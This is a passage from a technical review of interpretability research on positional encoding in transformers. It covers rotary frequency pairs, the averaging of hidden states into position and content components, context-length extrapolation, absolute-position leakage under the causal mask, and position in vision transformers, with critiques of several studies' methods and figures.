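Under these conditions, the contribution falls as distance grows and may later rise, but it stays below its value at distance zero. This lowers the scores of more distant tokens.

Pair 12 in Phi-1, a small model for writing code, is a clear example. It turns 0.001 radians per token, or about a third of a full turn over the 2,048-token context. In one head, its contribution to the attention score starts at about −35 and stays nearly constant for the first 50 tokens of distance. Softmax cancels a constant contribution, so removing the pair barely changes attention within that range. Further away, the waves from the faster pairs sometimes rise together again, and without pair 12 the head would then attend to distant tokens that it normally ignores.

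The geometry holds across quite different models. Among pairs whose average key was longer than 9, 99% complete less than one turn in Phi-1 and 100% do in both Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, compared with only about 30% of all pairs. The angle condition held for 94% of these long pairs in Phi-1, 79% in Llama 2 7B and 68% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. With a tolerance of 0.1 radians, it held for at least 94% in each model. This is good evidence that the pairs have the predicted shape, but Jonasson did not change them in a running model or measure performance on any task.

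Both accounts can be true, because one is about which tasks fail and the other is about what the average query and key do. Jin and colleagues replaced the large entries with an average over all queries or keys. This removed both the offset that tokens share in a pair of dimensions and any differences between tokens, so their results cannot distinguish Jonasson's explanation from matching by content.

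The short passkey test suggests that the large values do more than add a shared offset. A pair that completes less than one turn in 8,192 tokens turns less than 6 degrees in a 128-token prompt. A shared contribution would be almost constant over that distance, and softmax would largely cancel it. Yet disrupting the large values cut accuracy from 100% to below 10%. Differences between keys probably matter too. Jonasson found such a difference in the Phi-1 head. Only two keys out of more than 800 aligned with the average query in pair 12, and those two tokens attracted a large share of the attention. Losing this kind of difference could disrupt attention even in a short prompt, without the pair encoding what the prompt says.

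One test would be to replace every key in a large-valued pair with the average key for that pair, before rotation. This would preserve the shared offset and its dependence on distance while removing the differences between tokens. If performance held up, Jonasson's offset would be enough to explain the pair's importance. If performance collapsed, that would mean the model needs token-specific information in that pair, and restoring only the few unusual keys would show whether they account for the drop.

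### Why training divides the pairs

The preference for certain speeds develops during training. Wu and colleagues measured the squared amplitude of each pair's contribution in Qwen2.5 1.5B. With random weights, the pairs were almost equally strong. After training, most of the strength was in a restricted range of slow pairs, and the pattern was similar for general instructions and mathematics problems.

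They argue that a useful pair matches the distances over which information in the data remains relevant. Two tokens at distance *r* differ in angle by θ*r*, and the quantity 1 − cos(θ*r*) measures how clearly the pair distinguishes that distance from zero. It increases until the pair has made half a turn, then starts to fall, so different distances begin to look alike. If relevant information extends over a width of *W* tokens, the fastest pair that avoids this ambiguity has

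$$\theta = \frac{\pi}{W}$$

For a width of 512 tokens, the rotation frequency is about 0.006 radians per token, or a wavelength of 1,024 tokens. Faster pairs would separate nearby positions better but could make distant positions ambiguous. The theorem needs experimental support because it assumes that a pair must avoid this ambiguity over the whole width.

Wu and colleagues tested this prediction on artificial sequences of 4,096 tokens. They divided each sequence into blocks and gave every token in a block the same underlying value (1 or −1) plus random noise. A small two-layer model always had to predict the token 16 places back. Only the block length varied, from 32 to 2,048 tokens. As blocks became longer, the model relied on slower rotary pairs, and its average rotation speed followed 3.02 divided by the block length. The constant is close to the predicted π. Since the task and the sequence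 length stayed the same, the change must come from how far information persisted in the data.

Ordinary language has dependencies at many distances, from neighbouring words to themes that run through a document, so the theory predicts a mixture of speeds. The theory also roughly fits the positional band that Shi and colleagues found, at wavelengths of 1.3 to 2 times the training length. If the relevant width equals the training length, the preferred wavelength should be twice that length, near the upper end of the band.

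The theory does not explain why retrieval heads use even slower pairs, whose rotation hardly affects them, since by its measure such pairs distinguish positions poorly. Chiang and Yogatama's controlled experiment offers a reason, which is that pairs that stay aligned help with retrieval at unpredictable distances. Training thus seems to favour slow pairs for two purposes. Heads that represent long distances benefit from pairs that turn noticeably over the text, while heads that find matching content benefit from pairs that barely turn.

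### When to call a pair positional or semantic

Rotation speed alone is not enough to label a pair as positional or content-matching. Fast pairs are the safest to label as positional, since a large contribution from one must change rapidly with distance, though it also depends on content. Labeling a slow pair requires first calculating how far it turns over the distances in the text. A pair with a wavelength of 10,000 tokens turns 3.6 degrees over 100 tokens and 180 degrees over 5,000, so it could match content in a short prompt and depend strongly on position in a long one.

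The next step is to delete and freeze the pair in the head under study. The results have the following likely meanings:

| Deleting the pair | Freezing its rotation | Likely use in that head |
|---|---|---|
| Large effect | Small effect | Comparing content |
| Large effect | Large effect | Position, possibly combined with content |
| Small effect | Small effect | Little use, or other pairs compensate |
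| Small effect | Large effect | Unclear, because freezing may add a misleading constant |

"Semantic" is often too strong even for a pair in the first row, because the pair compares whatever the hidden states contain, which may include word meaning, token frequency or absolute position. "Content-matching" is safer if changing the words while keeping their positions fixed changes the pair's contribution as expected. The label should also specify the head and the text length, because the pair may be used differently by other heads or by the same head in a longer text.

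## Extracting the position component from hidden states at each layer

Song and Zhong average hidden states over many texts. This gives a position component at every layer and with every kind of positional encoding, even in models that have no input table of position embeddings to analyse.

### Splitting a hidden state into four parts

At a given layer, let $h_{c,t}$ be the hidden state at position *t* in text *c*. The decomposition is

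$$h_{c,t} = \mu + p_t + x_c + r_{c,t}$$

Here μ is the overall mean. The position component $p_t$ is the average over texts at position *t*, minus μ, and the text mean $x_c$ is the average over positions in text *c*, minus μ. The text mean and the remainder $r_{c,t}$ together make up the content component. This is the same split as in two-way analysis of variance, with position and text as the two factors.

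Suppose text A has the hidden states (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2), and text B has (−1, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, 4). The first coordinate identifies the text. The second grows with position, but twice as fast in B. The overall mean is (0, 1.5), and the other parts are:

| State | Position component | Text mean | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, position 1: (1, 0) | (0, −1.5) | (1, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| A, position 2: (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
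| A, position 3: (1, 2) | (0, 1.5) | (1, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| B, position 1: (−1, 0) | (0, −1.5) | (−1, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| B, position 2: (−1, 2) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| B, position 3: (−1, 4) | (0, 1.5) | (−1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |

A advances 1 per token and B advances 2, so the position component advances 1.5, the average. The remainder accounts for each text's difference from that average. The text means also differ along the second coordinate, because B advances further in the same number of tokens. As a result, the text mean of A has a cosine of −0.45 with the position component at position 3.

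If position had advanced at the same rate in B as in A, the text means would be (1, 0) and (−1, 0), at right angles to the position component, and every remainder would be zero. The position component and the text means can therefore overlap because position advances at different rates in different texts.

Measured from the overall mean, the six states have a total squared length of 17.5. Position accounts for 9 of this (51%), text for 7.5 (43%) and the remainder for 1 (6%). The squared lengths of these three parts add up exactly to the total because every text has one state at every position.

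```python
import numpy as np

# texts x positions x coordinates
H = np.array([[[ 1, 0], [ 1, 1], [ 1, 2]],
              [[-1, 0], [-1, 2], [-1, 4]]], dtype=float)

mu  = H.mean(axis=(0, 1))
pos = H.mean(axis=0) - mu
txt = H.mean(axis=1) - mu
rem = H - mu - pos[None, :, :] - txt[:, None, :]
```

### Choosing the texts

Texts of unequal length can create a false position signal. If text B stopped after two tokens, the average at position 3 would be (1, 2), from text A alone, and the first coordinate would appear to encode position. In a real sample, the averages at late positions would come only from long documents, which may differ from shorter ones in subject and style. Song and Zhong avoid this by using sequences of 512 tokens for all four of their main models, although Llama 2 can process longer texts.

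Their main measurements use 6,400 sequences. Storing the hidden states of all these sequences for one layer of GPT-2 small would take about 10 gigabytes, but computing the position component requires only a running total for each position. To check whether the sample is large enough, an analyst can compute the component from each half of the texts and compare the results.

Before averaging hidden states, researchers must decide how to handle start tokens. If every text begins with the same start token, the causal mask makes that token's hidden state identical in all of them, a fact Ruscio and colleagues use to trace absolute position in rotary models. Averaging then cannot separate the effect of the first position from that of the token itself. Song and Zhong drop the first token because it attracts so much attention that it distorts their plots. They also treat the final layer as an exception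 because its position component is usually small.

Each sequence should ideally start at a random point in its document, so that titles and opening sentences don't collect in the first positions.

### What the averages look like in trained models

Song and Zhong report the following averages across layers:

| Model | Texts | Estimated rank | Relative norm | Cosine with text means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
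| GPT-2 | OpenWebText | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | WikiText | 11.7 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| BERT | OpenWebText | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | OpenWebText | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 7B | OpenWebText | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2 7B | WikiText | 8.7 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | GitHub | 8.7 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The estimated rank is the number of directions in which the position components stand out from noise. It ranges from about 8 to 13 across models, including a small one trained on Shakespeare. Hidden states have 768 coordinates in BERT and GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama 2, so position takes up a small subspace in all three.

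The relative norm is the largest singular value of the position components divided by that of the full hidden states, after subtracting the overall mean from both. It compares only the strongest direction in each, so it is not a share of variance. In the worked example, the relative norm is also 0.84, although position accounts for only 51% of the variance.

On OpenWebText, GPT-2's relative norm stays above 0.97 up to layer 8, then falls to 0.84, 0.63 and 0.48 over the next three layers and to 0.08 in the final one, a steep decline that its average doesn't show. BERT's relative norm rises from 0.47 at the input to 0.98 at layer 5 before falling to 0.60. Llama 2's jumps from 0.04 to 0.15 in the first layer and then hardly changes over the next ten layers.

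The input layer of a model without position vectors provides a noise estimate. BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, and Llama 2, which uses rotary encoding, have only token embeddings at that layer, so any position component there must come from sampling noise or from words that tend to occur at certain positions. Averaging 6,400 unrelated vectors should leave noise of about 1/√6,400, or 0.0125, of their original spread. BLOOM's relative norm at the input is 0.012 to 0.013, so chance alone could explain it. The values at later layers are well above this level.

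GPT-2 and BERT, the two models with high relative norms, are also the only two that add position vectors at the input. This encoding is a likely reason for their higher norms, but the models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the encoding's effect.

Even when the rank is about 9, some directions hold much more of the position variance than others. Song and Zhong also report the stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. It is about 1.9 in most layers of GPT-2, so one direction holds roughly half the position variance. In the early layers of Llama 2 after the input, it is 1.00, so one direction holds nearly all the variance. A few positions with extremely large vectors could produce such a value. Plotting the length of the position component at each position would show whether they do.

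Song and Zhong describe position means and text means as nearly orthogonal. This description fits GPT-2, where the cosine is about 0.05, much better than Llama 2, where it is 0.19 to 0.32. The Llama 2 values are about two to three times the random baseline they give, which is about 0.1.

Their paper describes the cosine as an average over pairs of vectors in one place and as a maximum in another, which affects the comparison with chance. For random vectors with 768 coordinates, the average absolute cosine is about 0.03, and the largest among 16,000 pairs is about 0.15. GPT-2's 0.05 is therefore above chance if it is an average but below chance if it is a maximum. For Llama 2's 4,096 coordinates, these values are about 0.01 and 0.06, so its overlap exceeds chance either way. Part of that overlap could still come from position advancing at different rates, as in the worked example.

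The text means mostly reflect topic. In GPT-2 on OpenWebText, the text means of sequences from the same document have an average cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for sequences from different documents. The difference is smaller in Llama 2 on WikiText, where the averages are 0.60 for the same document and 0.47 for different documents.

### Why smooth change needs few directions

Song and Zhong prove that the smooth change of the position components along a text is enough to explain both their low rank and their slow waves. They scale every position component to length 1 and collect the cosines between all pairs in a matrix. If *k* slow cosine waves are used to rebuild that matrix, the error is at most

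$$\frac{6}{(8k)^m}\,D_m$$

where $D_m$ measures how abruptly the matrix changes, using differences of order *m*, and an error of 1 would be as large as the matrix itself can get. With ten waves, the factor in front of $D_m$ is 0.075 for *m* = 1 and 0.0009 for *m* = 2. A few slow waves therefore suffice unless the matrix has sharp jumps. Low rank and slow waves are two consequences of smoothness, so they should not count as independent evidence about how a model represents position.

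The measurements fit the theorem. In GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies account for 99.7% of the strength of the cosine matrix. BERT's waves have higher frequencies, and the ten lowest account for only 70% when the input is computer code.

Packing many positions into a small subspace can also make the similarity between positions oscillate with distance. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) averaged Claude 3.5 Haiku's hidden states for each number of characters since the last line break. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance of the 150 averages. As two character counts moved further apart, the cosine similarity between their averages fell below zero, then rose above it again.

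Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern without a language model by arranging vectors in a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, and compressing them into five dimensions. Periodic rises in cosine similarity therefore don't show that a model computes sines or uses a particular wavelength.

Smoothness depends on the training data. Song and Zhong trained a four-layer transformer to add two numbers of 5 to 10 digits, writing each problem as a string of characters. The cosine matrix had visible breaks, and its ten lowest frequencies accounted for only about half of its strength. The model was over 99% accurate on the lengths it had trained on, but 32.6%, 8.0%, 11.1% and 9.9% accurate on numbers of one, two, three and four digits. A version with rotary position embeddings had similar breaks and also failed on short numbers.

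Song and Zhong believe that the lack of smoothness limits how well the model generalises to other lengths, but the experiment shows only that the two occur together. The breaks may also partly reflect the format of the problems, because the first five characters are always digits, while the plus sign can appear only in the next six places. Averaging by position would make that change in symbols appear as a change in the position component.

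### What happens beyond the context window

In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) use the same averaging to study why models fail on texts longer than their training texts. They averaged hidden states over 32,000 equal-length samples in several versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Each version was trained further on 2,048-token texts with a different positional encoding or attention pattern. Their "positional vector" includes the overall mean, so it equals $\mu + p_t$ in the notation above.

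After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct positional vectors, but by layer 7 all positions did. In a version of the model whose attention reached back only 512 tokens, the number of distinct positions grew by about 512 with each layer, as if the signal were spreading from the start of the text.

To test the role of the first tokens, Dong and colleagues removed different parts of their value vectors and measured perplexity:

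| Part removed from the first few tokens | TinyLlama, rotary | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.06 | 6.74 |
| Entire value | 11.98 | 16.27 |
| Overall mean and position component | 12.28 | 17.20 |
| Position component only | Above 1,000 | Above 1,000 |
| Content component | 6.63 | 17.6 |

They conclude that the first tokens anchor the position signal for the rest of the text. The fourth row is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because removing the position component alone did far more damage than removing the entire value. A likely reason is that removing only the position component leaves the overall mean in place. Many heads attend strongly to the first tokens, so the edit would add an ordinary token's average value to hidden states throughout the text. The third row measures the positional vectors' contribution more fairly. There, position mattered more than content in TinyLlama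 and about as much as content in Llama 3.

TinyLlama without positional encoding provides clearer evidence that the positional vectors of the first tokens anchor those of later tokens. When the positional vectors of the first four tokens were removed, those of later tokens had a cosine similarity of −0.18 to their original values. Removing the positional vectors of tokens 4 to 256 instead gave a similarity of 0.91.

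The researchers then gave the models 8,192-token texts. In most versions, the positional vectors beyond position 2,048 moved away from those within the training length, and perplexity rose sharply. The two exceptions limited how far back attention could reach, and their positional vectors stayed close to those within the training length. In Llama 3 8B, perplexity rose from 6.74 at its limit of 8,192 tokens to above 1,000 at twice that length. Average attention to the first tokens fell from 0.467 within the limit to 0.005 in the last quarter of the longer text.

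In rotary models, the rotation angles also become unfamiliar beyond the training length, so the drift in positional vectors may be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause. Dong and colleagues tested whether the drift causes the failure in the version without positional encoding. At layer 4, they subtracted each token's positional vector and added one from a stretched copy of the original series of vectors, so that position 4,000 received roughly the vector from position 2,000. They left the first four tokens unchanged.

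On a collection of books, this edit lowered perplexity at 4,096 tokens from above 1,000 to 15.58, but raised it at 2,048 tokens from 11.92 to 13.54. At 8,192 tokens, a stronger stretch gave a perplexity of 73.79, worse than the 46.59 from an existing method that multiplies all attention scores by a constant. The edit also lowered perplexity at 4,096 tokens from 110.7 to 29.5 in a second model that the team trained from scratch.

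This is good evidence that the averaged vectors affect the model's predictions, because the edit left the content component at that layer unchanged. The evidence covers only models without positional encoding, and the team chose the layer and the size of the stretch by testing several options.

Methods for extending the context length of rotary models seem to stretch the positional vectors in a similar way. When Dong and colleagues doubled the context length by adjusting the rotation speeds, the series of vectors stretched by a factor of 2.05 and perplexity hardly changed. At four times the original length, the series stretched by a factor of 3.75 and perplexity rose from about 6.0 to 6.8.

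### What averaging can miss

Some text is more common at certain positions, such as import statements at the start of code files, and this can create false signals of position. One control is to repeat the analysis on random tokens, which have no such regularities. When Song and Zhong did this with BLOOM, the estimated rank was still about 10, and the ten lowest frequencies accounted for 95.6% of the strength of the cosine matrix. The general shape of BLOOM's position component therefore does not depend on wording, although averages from ordinary text may still contain some effect of wording.

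Interactions between position and text are harder to detect. Suppose text A has the states (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2), as before, but text B has the states (−1, 0), (−1, −1) and (−1, −2). The average at every position is (0, 0), so the position component is zero and all the positional information is in the remainder. Multiplying the two coordinates of any state still gives 0, 1 or 2, which identifies its position.

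Song and Zhong acknowledge that the remainder in trained models is not negligible and contains information about individual tokens. Its size alone is not enough to determine how much of it is positional. Computing a separate position component for each kind of text, such as news or code, would reveal interactions that depend on genre.

Another way to check the averages is to compare them with a probe, and the two sometimes agree. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examined DINO, a vision transformer, using position averages from 1 million images and a linear classifier trained to predict each image patch's position. Both methods gave similar results at each layer, with position occupying many directions in the early layers and about two in the last ones.

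Averaging hidden states by token position can also miss a signal that follows a different count. Gurnee and colleagues studied a character count that returns to zero at every line break. The hundredth token might be at the start of a line in one text and near the end in another, so averaging by token position would largely cancel the signal. The model still uses this signal, since replacing the average for the true character count with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break. Similar signals could follow position within a sentence, paragraph or conversation turn, and finding them requires averaging by those positions instead.

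## Tracing absolute position in rotary models

Rotary language models distinguish absolute positions, even though rotary encoding gives their attention heads only the distances between tokens. Adding 1,000 to every position index in a text changes none of these distances, so the model's output stays the same. In Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, Ruscio and colleagues found attention scores that change along the text even for pairs of tokens the same distance apart.

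These facts are compatible because a token's absolute position is its distance from the start of the text. A model can recover absolute position from ordinary attention if it can detect the first token or how many tokens it has averaged over.

### How the mask creates a position signal

Under the causal mask, a head that attends evenly gives the first token 1/*n* of its attention at position *n*. If that token has a distinctive value vector, the head adds less of it to the hidden state at each later position. The next layer computes its queries and keys from those hidden states, so its attention scores can depend on absolute position even though the rotation supplies only the distance between tokens.

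The effect remains when scores vary with distance. Counting positions from 0, if the score between tokens *i* and *j* is *f*(*i* − *j*), the attention weight is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp f(i-j)}{\sum_{d=0}^{i} \exp f(d)}$$

The numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator gains a term with each token. If distant tokens have low scores, the added terms soon become negligible, so this effect is strongest near the start of the sequence.

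Extra attention to the first token stretches the signal over a longer text. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) describes a head in which the start token has a score of *a* and every other token a score of 0. After *i* further tokens, the start token's share is $e^a/(e^a+i)$ and the others' combined share is $i/(e^a+i)$. Rescaling these two numbers to a vector of length 1 gives (cos φ, sin φ), where

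$$\varphi(i) = \arctan\frac{i}{e^a}$$

With $e^a = 1$, the angle is 84 degrees after 10 tokens and 89 degrees after 100, so later positions are nearly indistinguishable. With $e^a = 100$, it is 6 degrees after 10 tokens, 45 after 100 and 84 after 1,000.

This construction uses two coordinates for position. The one by Kazemnejad and colleagues needs three, and *StableMask* (2024), which alters the causal mask, needs two. The proofs show that a few coordinates could hold absolute position, but trained models may store it quite differently.

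The mask creates a position signal even without a distinctive first token. *Behind RoPE* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model with no learned weights, in which each layer adds to a token's vector a weighted average of that vector and all earlier ones. The inputs are unrelated vectors of equal length. By the paper's formula, the state at position 50 after one layer has an expected cosine similarity of about 0.018 with the state at position 1, 0.029 with position 10 and 0.034 with position 49. An early token's average consists mostly of its own vector, so adding it makes the token's state longer but no more like later states. Normalising the length then shrinks the part the early state shares with later ones.

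The differences are faint after one layer but grow over the next few. They explain why Zuo and colleagues found that neighbouring tokens have more similar hidden states. Kim and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without positional encoding, and its query and key matrices made the pattern much stronger. When they added rotary encoding to the model that has no weights, its scores depended only on distance if they left out the mask, but not if they included it. They saw the same distortion in Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3 8B.

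But the mask alone provides limited information about position. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained models on sequences with a positional bias at either the beginning or the end. With a causal mask and no positional encoding, the models learned only the bias at the beginning. Kim and colleagues found that the mask favours nearby tokens, but they measured scores within a layer. Over many layers, early tokens can still gain influence because their content also reaches the end of the text through the tokens in between.

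### Models with no positional encoding

Language models trained without positional encodings show how much information about position the causal mask can supply. Haviv and colleagues found that the perplexity gap between such models and ones with learned position vectors shrank from 0.11 at 125 million parameters to 0.05 at 1.3 billion. Their probe did no better than chance at the input but could predict absolute position within four layers, and by the middle of the network it was about as accurate as in the model with learned vectors. Shuffling the tokens before a given token raised the loss on that token from about 4 to 11, so the model relies on word order.

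A model can rely on order without using absolute position directly. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that once the first layer has written absolute position into the hidden states, later layers can compute attention scores that depend on distance. In small models trained on tasks such as copying and addition, they find that attention without a positional encoding is most similar to attention with T5's distance-based bias and least similar to attention with rotary or absolute encodings. So even if a probe recovers absolute position, the model may mainly use distance.

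Rotary encoding is classed as a relative scheme, but on addition problems with written-out steps, the distances over which rotary models attended looked more like those of models with absolute encodings than those of models with other relative schemes.

### The regression of Ruscio and colleagues

Ruscio and colleagues measured how far rotary models depart from relying on distance alone. Their main comparison covers Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B, with some tests on Llama 3.2 1B. They used 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens and sampled 4,000 query–key pairs for each head.

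They define their measure on the scores before softmax. A baseline regression has one free parameter for every distance, so it can fit any average pattern that depends on distance alone. A second regression adds the query position *i* and the key position *j*. The "leakage" of absolute position is the increase in explained variance:

$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{base}}$$

The baseline already accounts for *i* − *j*, so adding *i* and *j* gives the regression only one new degree of freedom, a linear trend along the text at fixed distance. The regression will capture only part of a curved dependence, such as 1/*n*.

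Leakage is small on average but statistically clear. Its mean over heads is between 0.014 and 0.018 in the three models, but the strongest heads reach 0.05 in Llama 3.2 1B, 0.11 in Qwen and 0.24 in Mistral. In Llama, random tokens give about the same result as ordinary text, so wording is probably not the cause.

Most of the leakage comes from the first 25 tokens. The table gives the mean by query position, with the causal mask in place and with it removed:

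| Query positions | Llama, mask | Llama, no mask | Mistral, mask | Mistral, no mask | Qwen, mask | Qwen, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 | 0.114 | 0.313 | 0.161 | 0.254 | 0.050 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.065 | 0.015 |
| 12–24 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| 25–49 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 200–255 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

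Turning off the rotation multiplied mean leakage by 2.1 to 3.2. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that rotation normally obscures position information in the queries and keys. But leakage is a share of total variance, and turning off rotation also removes variance due to distance. The share could therefore rise without any increase in the effect of absolute position.

Removing the mask cut mean leakage to 35% of its original value in Llama, 12% in Mistral and 9% in Qwen. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the leakage that disappeared to the softmax denominator, which grows with the number of visible tokens, and the leakage that remained to position information in the residual stream.

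This attribution doesn't fit the measure, because scores before softmax do not contain the denominator. The denominator can affect these scores only in later layers, after it has changed the hidden states. The share attributed to the mask would then also reach the scores through the residual stream.

First-layer attention scores come directly from the token embeddings, so removing the mask cannot change them, and any leakage there should remain in full. But Ruscio and colleagues report that about 50% remains in Mistral's first layer and between 15% and 30% in every layer of Qwen. They may have fitted the regression to a quantity computed after softmax, or the runs with and without the mask may have differed in some other way. Repeating the first-layer measurement on both scores and weights would settle which explanation is correct.

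The reported percentages also contradict each other. In Mistral, about 50% to 90% of the leakage remains in each layer, but only 12% remains over the whole model, which no weighted average of the layers could produce. The layer figures for Llama (50% to 70%) and Qwen (15% to 30%) are also all above their whole-model totals of 35% and 9%.

Ruscio and colleagues also acknowledge that their calculation assumes the two sources simply add up, and that the models never trained without a mask. The experiments are good evidence that absolute position affects attention and that the mask contributes, but the exact split is unreliable. Their explanation of why the models differ, which credits Qwen's altered rotation speeds and Mistral's sliding window, is also unreliable. A sliding window has no effect on text that fits within it, and these passages had only 256 tokens.

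### Attention to the first token

Llama and Mistral each put the same start token before every text. The attention mask lets that token attend only to itself, so its hidden state at each layer is the same whatever text follows. Ruscio and colleagues measured no variation in it across eight prompts at any layer they checked. In the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B, this hidden state has a length of about 593, around 14 times that of a typical token.

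Many heads attend strongly to the start token, and their attention depends more on the token than on its position. Moving the start token to position 8 in Llama 3.2 1B gave that position an average weight of 0.92 in the strongest head, although position 0 still received 0.59. Replacing the start token with an uncommon word reduced the weight at position 0 to below 0.05.

Qwen2.5 adds no start token, so its first hidden state depends on the first word of the text. In two heads of layer 5, that word's identity accounted for 91% and 86% of the variance along the main direction of the head's output. Such heads copy a mark of the first token into later hidden states. The mark can also encode position if its size changes as more tokens share the attention.

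To test the first token's contribution, Ruscio and colleagues replaced the start token's embedding in Llama 3.2 3B with that of a random token. Leakage at positions 0 to 4 fell by 40%, from 0.115 to 0.068. Replacing the first token's state with the average state from the middle of the passage reduced leakage by 22% when done only at layer 11, but raised it by 28% when done at every layer. They attribute the increase to the replacement making the first position's state vary between texts, when it is normally constant.

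They ran all three tests with the mask removed, to isolate what they call the residual-stream part. Without a mask, the first token attends to the whole text, so its trajectory is no longer fixed. The 40% therefore measures how much the start token's embedding matters in that altered model, and the fixed trajectory could matter more or less in the ordinary one.

Some of the leakage may not reflect position. Query positions 0 to 4 allow 15 query–key pairs, and the first token is the key in five of them. Among pairs at the same distance, the one that includes the first token always comes earliest. An unusual score for the first token would therefore look like a trend along the text, even if every other score depended only on distance. Repeating the regression without the first token would separate the two effects.

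### One coordinate or many?

If later tokens do hold absolute position, the signal could be in one coordinate or spread over many directions. In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked for single coordinates, which they call channels, whose values rose or fell steadily with position. They first averaged hidden states over 2,000 random strings of 1,000 tokens and discarded the first 30 positions.

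They found such coordinates in every language model they report, including coordinate 213 in Mistral 7B and coordinate 2,393 in Llama 2 7B. A version of TinyLlama with no positional encoding also had one, so rotation isn't needed to produce them.

Two interventions on Mistral by Yu and colleagues suggest that the absolute position information in coordinate 213 comes from the causal mask. Subtracting 200 from the position indices of tokens 400 to 600 hardly changed the coordinate's value, but stopping those tokens from attending to the first 400 changed it sharply.

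They then edited the coordinate while Mistral searched a list of 50 key–value pairs for one value. Subtracting 0.3 from coordinate 213 at one pair's tokens, in layers 15 to 20, made the model attend more to that pair than to the first pair in the list. This happened whether or not the prompt asked for that pair. An equal change to a coordinate that doesn't track position would be a useful control, because any sufficiently large edit might increase attention.

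Yu and colleagues also used these coordinates to improve models that neglect information in the middle of a prompt. Rescaling one coordinate raised Llama 2 7B's average accuracy on questions about 20 documents from 31.3% to 40.6%, and Mistral's from 59.5% to 60.9%, but it lowered Llama 2 13B's accuracy at key–value retrieval from 71.0% to 53.9%. The gains show that rescaling the coordinate can be useful, but they don't show that the model mainly stores position there, because each coordinate was chosen partly for how well rescaling it worked on test problems. The search usually found dozens or hundreds of coordinates with a roughly steady trend, which suggests that positional information is spread more widely.

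Ruscio and colleagues found a very different result in Llama 3.2 1B. At one layer, they removed the direction that best predicted position, and mean leakage fell by only 3%. Switching off the 52 heads that attended most to the first token reduced it by 8%, while switching off 52 random heads reduced it by 17%. They infer that the signal is spread over many directions. The random heads are a fair control for the 52 chosen heads, but removing the direction needs to be compared with removing a random direction.

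The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Yu and colleagues | Ruscio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
| Positions | First 30 left out of the search | Effect mostly in the first 25 |
| Intervention | Shift one coordinate at chosen tokens in six layers | Remove one direction at one layer |
| Measure | Attention from the last token to a key–value pair | Variance in attention scores, averaged over heads |

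Their results can both be correct. Suppose position contributes equally to a score through ten directions. Removing one leaves 90% of the effect, but shifting that one by ten times its usual range can move the score as much as all ten normally do. Yu and colleagues' edit shows that one coordinate can influence attention, while Ruscio and colleagues tested whether attention depends on one direction.

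A decisive experiment would run both interventions in the same model, on texts of at least 1,000 tokens. It would estimate the position component at each layer by averaging over texts, then separately remove the single coordinate, the direction that best predicts position, and the leading 2, 4, 8 and 16 principal components of the position component. Each removal should apply at every layer from some point on, so that later layers cannot restore the signal, and each needs a control that removes the same amount of variance from other directions. Removing the single coordinate should eliminate most of the model's dependence on position if that coordinate holds most of the signal, but if many directions share the signal, the dependence should decline gradually as more components are removed.

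### Vision transformers read position from the image edge

Rotary vision transformers have no causal mask, so any absolute position must come from another source. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) studied four of these models on images divided into 14 by 14 patches. Half of each head's frequency pairs rotate with the patch's row and half with its column.

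The two halves hold separate information. Switching off the row rotations throughout the network reduced the row probe's accuracy to about 8%, close to the 7% expected by chance, while the column probe's accuracy stayed within 7 percentage points of its original value. Switching off the column rotations had the reverse effect.

Absolute position comes mainly from the border of the image. After four layers, probes identified the row or column of edge patches with 95% to 100% accuracy, compared with only 14% to 56% for central patches. When Mannes and colleagues stopped patches from attending to the special tokens that precede the image, accuracy at the edge was still 72% to 91%. An edge patch has neighbours on only one side, so its attention weights differ from those of an interior patch. The start of a text is a similar boundary, which is consistent with leakage being concentrated in the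 first tokens. This result complicates the claim by Lequeu and colleagues that rotary encoders retain no lasting trace of position.

Rotary models can also recover positional information in later layers. Mannes and colleagues switched off all rotations in the first six of 12 layers and restored them in the rest. They then measured how closely similarity between hidden states followed distance on the grid, shuffling the image content so that only position could produce the pattern. By the last layer, the models had recovered 50% to 71% of the lost structure. But in four models with learned position vectors, the structure did not return after the researchers removed about 20 positional features near the input.

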